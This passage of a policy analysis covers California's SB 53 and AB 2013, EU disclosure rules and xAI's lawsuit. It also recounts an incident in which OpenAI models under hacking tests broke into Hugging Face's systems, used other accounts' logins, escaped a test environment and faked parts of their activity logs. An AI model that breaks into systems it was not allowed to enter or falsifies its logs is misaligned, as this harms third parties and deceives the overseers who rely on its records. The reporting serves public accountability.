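OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it, and decided whether the model met its conditions. The law doesn't settle whether a company may do all three. OpenAI had to publish a new version of the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days if the passage in the system card materially changed the framework, but not if the passage only clarified it. SB 53 gives no test for telling a clarification from a material change.

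The complaint still shows that the law had some benefit. The Midas Project compared two published documents, found an apparent conflict and could cite a statute. Within days, OpenAI had to publicly explain its interpretation and describe its evidence. Parliamentarians had got much less from Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no finding or penalty since. The office was still setting up an AI oversight programme that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Without a ruling, other developers don't know whether they can read an ambiguous promise in their own favour.

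### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

The July incident became public in stages:

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not say whose agent it was.
- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced.
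- On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used logins for four accounts on other services. Its update ran to seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.
- On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own review of how the models had behaved.

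OpenAI gave its fuller account after other AI executives had demanded one, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity, but 15 state attorneys general asserted in a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) on 3 August that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI. Both could be true if OpenAI saw odd activity without knowing where it led. A compulsory report that gave the date of discovery would have put the company's account of the timing on record.

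The August reviews couldn't resolve this. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated. METR had more freedom to criticise when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

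Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement. That fits the theory of unravelling, but the news may also have prompted them to search their records. Disclosure was still incomplete in September, when Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not made public.

### Why the break-in fell below the threshold

On 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

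- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The closest match to the law's criteria is deception, because METR's review found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. That is not obvious from the text, because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception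 of OpenAI. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the state could have concluded that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

Illinois uses the same four definitions. Its faster 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because it applies only to incidents that meet one of them. Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That claim can't be tested, but the bill would at least have required outside auditors.

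EU law came closer to covering the break-in. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model. But the act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption probably applies to OpenAI's unreleased prototype, and less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol. The act also defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, such as harm to health, property or critical infrastructure, so the theft of test answers may not qualify. Incident reports are also confidential, so the public would not have learned of the break-in from one.

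### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

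OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not an incident that OpenAI had disclosed on 20 July, in which another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Unless the amendment also widened the duty to report, a developer could monitor its models closely without disclosing what it saw.

OpenAI's request for more regulation has an obvious commercial advantage for the company. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the cost of such monitoring could protect established companies from smaller rivals. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier about the burden of regulation on small firms. An exemption for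 smaller developers, like the one already in SB 53, would address much of this concern about smaller rivals.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time for an amendment. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure. Other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have bills on the same model, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

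OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard, and it wants Congress to pass one in early 2027 with mandatory safety rules and a way to pause development. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, has called for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training method that he blames for the incident. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting alone. A federal law could override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

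### Investigations under older laws

Because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, officials turned to their general powers. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI, citing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records, including any on earlier intrusions, and to protect whistleblowers. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena.

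They also told OpenAI to stop testing its models' hacking ability in this way until it could show that it had the tests under control. That is understandable after an escape, but these tests produce much of the information in system cards. Running fewer of them will reduce accidents during testing, but it will also leave a developer with less to tell the public about what its models can do.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into OpenAI and other developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that the company's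 lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

A subpoena gives documents to officials, who may never publish them. A trial could reveal more, including when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving, a question the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine. Members of Congress have had less success. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs Casar had asked for.

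### A first step, or a standard that companies write themselves

*Trust but Verify* (2026) argues for starting with transparency. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. A disclosure law gives them evidence for better rules later. One of the paper's writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, so they have some stake in the approach. But even Anthropic's tests have become outdated quickly, and a test written into a 2024 statute probably would have too. States have also built on the first disclosure law, as Congress did with mortgage data. Illinois added an audit requirement less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

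Critics reply that the law holds companies only to standards they choose. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Such a law can penalise precision. If one developer promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until outside testers have approved its safeguards, and another promises to "apply appropriate mitigations", only the first is likely to face a complaint. That gives its lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises.

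There are signs of this kind of retreat. The Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Competition could explain these changes even without SB 53, but the law allows them as long as each company publishes the new wording and a justification.

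The argument from evidence also requires that the evidence become available. SB 53 did not require a report on one of the most instructive AI accidents of 2026, and the state's first yearly summary of incidents may omit it. Summaries of internal risks are confidential. At the August hearing, Assembly privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

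The case for letting companies write the rules is much weaker for accidents than for safeguards. Legislators may not know how to make a model safe, but they can require a developer to report whenever its model enters someone else's computer system without permission. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The Office of Emergency Services has a fair point that the state doesn't need to hear about every security incident at an AI company, but a duty to report only break-ins to other people's systems would exclude most of them. That duty would also be easier to defend in court, because a break-in is a fact about the company's own conduct, whereas a forecast of catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in November.

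## Training-data disclosure

AI developers resist disclosure about training data more than any other kind, mainly because copyright owners can use it in court. A frontier model is trained on trillions of words and often more than a billion images, and developers copied much of this material without permission. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, and a list of the works in a training set would show copyright owners which claims they might bring. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits over books allegedly pirated to train Grok, xAI's model, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

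Developers also resist disclosure because of rivals. xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument is more convincing for data that a company paid experts to write than for web pages that any competitor can copy.

Privacy is a good reason not to release training data, which contains personal information, but a weak reason not to describe it. Researchers at two Californian universities asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for the personal data those companies held on them, including any used for training. None of the replies covered the training data, according to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

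### What each user needs

People who want information about training data need it for different purposes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation, which describes the data, from access to the data. Access can mean finding out whether a particular work is in the dataset, seeing a sample, or getting the whole dataset.

Someone choosing between two chatbots may only need documentation of the training data. An author who wants a licence fee needs to know whether a particular book was used. A researcher who suspects that a model gives women poor medical advice because of its training data needs at least a sample of that data. Shen and colleagues find that, for personal information, current laws require only documentation, regardless of the protection legislators intended.

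Outsiders can't easily get the answer by questioning the model, which may have learned from a work without ever reproducing it.

### The creators' campaigns

Writers, artists and publishers have mostly asked legislators for something close to a list of the works used in training. In the United States, the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed a 2024 bill that would have required developers, before releasing a model, to file a summary of the copyrighted works used to train it. Congress never voted on the bill.

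In the UK, Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, tried in 2025 to add a similar duty to a data bill. More than 400 artists and public figures, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, signed a letter supporting her. The Lords voted for versions of the amendment several times, but the House of Commons rejected them. The bill became law that June with only a promise of government reports on the subject.

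Campaigners did better in the EU because the AI Act already required a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content, so they could concentrate on what that phrase should mean. The digital-policy group Open Future drew up a blueprint for the summary. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the EU's AI Office adopted the blueprint's categories of data source in its official template but asked for broad ranges of dataset size instead of precise figures.

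Copyright holders had also objected to a draft of the accompanying code of practice, saying it set such a low bar that it gave them "no meaningful assistance" when AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) reached their work (Fortune, 2025). Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that a coalition of 38 creators' and rightsholders' organisations remained dissatisfied with the final package.

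### California's AB 2013

California passed its own law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website before making a generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
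4. the types of data
5. whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
9. how the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
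12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which is data made by AI.

The law covers many more developers than SB 53, which puts most of its duties on a few large companies. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, whether or not users pay, if the system was released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that a company that retrains someone else's model for its customers may need its own summary. The only exemptions are for some security, aviation and defence systems, so small developers are covered too.

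AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law. AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level", and as of January 2026 the attorney general had neither issued guidance on the law nor enforced it.

### Can an illustrator learn whether a developer used her drawing?

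OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI states that it trains on images, some of which "may be protected by copyright", and that it began collecting data in about 2018, but it names no website, dataset or licensing partner. It gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, although it released GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers, but readers have no way to tell.

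xAI's California summary also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). She can't get an answer from either. Other developers seem to have waited to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post, and Goodwin expects them to follow those examples. If the state accepts them, a few vague paragraphs will become the normal way to comply.

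The EU template requires more disclosure, with separate questions on public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data. Developers must also summarise which websites supplied the most content. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI is xAI's new name.

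| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | xAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Named source of images | None | X, the social network |
| Image licences from rightsholders | Neither yes nor no | Yes |
| Name of the crawler | GPTBot | xAI Web Crawler |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Websites that supplied the most content | Categories, such as "region-specific portals" | Categories, and X |

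An illustrator who posts her work on X learns the most from training-data disclosure. xAI trained on images from X and has committed not to use posts from people who have opted out. If she never opted out, her drawings may well be in the data, though she can't confirm it.

Someone who has posted a picture on her own website can search the site's visitor records for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. A visit would show that the crawler had reached the page, but not that OpenAI kept the picture or trained on it. She can also tell GPTBot not to visit in future.

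An illustrator who wants to know whether an image generator was trained on her work is most likely to get a firm answer when it was not. Bria reports that it trained its image generator Bria 3.2 only on licensed images. If that is true, an illustrator who never licensed her work can conclude that the model was not trained on it.

The dates in OpenAI's two documents also seem inconsistent. The California summary gives about 2018 as the start of data collection, but the EU summary gives March 2013 as the start of crawling, more than two years before OpenAI existed. A journalist could ask OpenAI whether the earlier date covers archives that others compiled, such as Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that OpenAI names as a source of text.

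### Who has published an EU summary

The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that looked like one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although most of these companies had released new models by then.

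*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) scored the five documents on up to 242 points each. Apertus, a family of open models from a Swiss public initiative, got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

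Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries by early December, with another 46 models apparently lacking one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase, since the duty had not changed, but developers also released more models and the researchers got better at finding the documents. Some of the 46 may not need their own summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might count as a version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

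Disclosure increased, but its quality did not. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Grok 4.5 a C for both, and most of Anthropic's Claude models a C and a D+. In August it reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and accused most of them of trying to "box-tick their way out" of the duty. Most also named Common Crawl without giving the edition, so readers could not check which pages it contained.

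The graders favour fuller disclosure and chose how much each question counted, so a C+ partly reflects their judgement. They also leave out sections that don't apply, which helps developers with simple sources. Bria got an A for usefulness in the first round, partly because the template requires little detail about licensed data. Still, anyone can open the documents and see that the website names are missing.

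The template is partly to blame. Its top range for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so Maynard found Gemini 3 Pro in the same range as SmolLM3, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. The rule on websites is also unclear. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported doubts about how to apply a requirement to list the top 10%. An illustrator's own site would rarely be large enough to make such a list, but a platform where thousands of artists post their work might be, and she would learn far more from seeing it named than from "community and general-interest sites".

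### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It makes three arguments.

xAI first argues that AB 2013 takes its property. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without fair payment, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI contends that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals what to collect. Its argument is stronger because AB 2013 covers systems released before legislators passed it, when a developer could reasonably have expected secrecy. SB 53, by contrast, lets companies redact trade secrets. But the claim works only if the law requires a company to reveal a secret, and Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty.

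xAI also argues that the law is too vague to obey. Its complaint asked whether "the Internet" would be enough to identify a source, according to PPC Land. There is some tension between this and the first argument, since a company that doesn't know how much detail the law requires can't be sure that the law will destroy its secrets. A cautious company might publish too much, though, to avoid a lawsuit. In its EU summary xAI itself answered the question about large public datasets with "publicly available sources from the Internet".

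The third argument, compelled speech, matters most for other laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and an appeals court had used it in 2014 to strike down the conflict-minerals label. The result usually depends on how strictly the judges examine the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling reason for the law and show that it is tightly fitted to that reason. Few laws survive.
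- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, the state needs a substantial reason. The law must directly serve it without going much further than necessary.
- Under rational-basis review, a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim is enough. Courts apply a version of this test to rules that make companies state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. It comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Zauderer*, about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might owe court costs.

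xAI wants strict scrutiny, partly on the ground that the state wants the information in order to look for bias in AI, which is a political controversy. The statute doesn't ask about bias, however, only about data. California wants the most lenient test. It argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's faults might come from.

In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The lawyer Jason Loring (2026) stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional.

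xAI appealed. Its brief argued that the only state interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", and that even Bernal had agreed this was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). This may be its best point. The vaguer the summaries that California accepts, the weaker the claim that they destroy trade secrets, but the harder it also becomes to show that they help anyone choose an AI system.

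The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

Nine days before the hearing, the same court had let California require companies to report their own emissions but blocked it from requiring reports on other companies' emissions and future climate risks. Most of AB 2013 resembles the requirement the court allowed, because the size and sources of a dataset are facts about the developer's own product. The requirement to disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material is less simple, since the answer can depend on a legal judgement about other people's rights.

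A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and perhaps disclosure rules outside AI. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a lawyer who organised a brief against xAI expects California to win. Even a ruling that keeps intermediate scrutiny would encourage more lawsuits, because the state would have to produce evidence that each disclosure does some good. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on its own brief, argues for a more relaxed test for laws that require companies to give people accurate information about their products.

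### Listing every work

A California bill on copyrighted material in training data, AB 412, would have answered the illustrator's question directly. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025. Under the original text, a copyright owner who did not receive the required list or notice could sue the developer for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal fees (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2025). That December, OpenAI urged state lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright owners whether their works were in the data, and pointed to its agreements with news organisations (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*, 2025).

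The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that once graded companies on transparency, objected that developers could not comply. Copyright registration records don't include a searchable copy of every work, so a developer can't check all its data against them. A drawing copied from a blog rarely comes with its owner's name or a registration number. The foundation also feared that large companies would absorb the cost and small developers would give up.

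That is a strong objection to compiling a complete list in advance, but a much weaker one to answering a request, because the owner then supplies the work. The illustrator would upload her drawing, and the developer would reduce it to a digital fingerprint and search the training data for the same fingerprint. OpenAI already lists this kind of matching among the measures it may use to keep illegal content out of its data.

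Shen and colleagues note that how well the search works would depend on how long and distinctive the material is. A novel contains thousands of passages that appear nowhere else, but a search for a four-line poem might find quotations of it in other people's books, and a drawing that someone cropped or recoloured might not match. Developers would also have to keep a searchable index of data they may since have deleted. For small developers that train on public datasets, the dataset's publisher could run the search once for all of them.

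The penalty might be too low to get honest answers from large developers. At the price Anthropic paid, admitting to 100,000 pirated books would cost $300 million, while refusing to answer would cost $100 million plus legal fees if each book counted as one violation. Developers that bought their books lawfully would have less to fear, since Anthropic's price was for pirated copies. A court could also order a developer to answer, but someone would still have to check the answer. In a copyright suit in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used so few, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.
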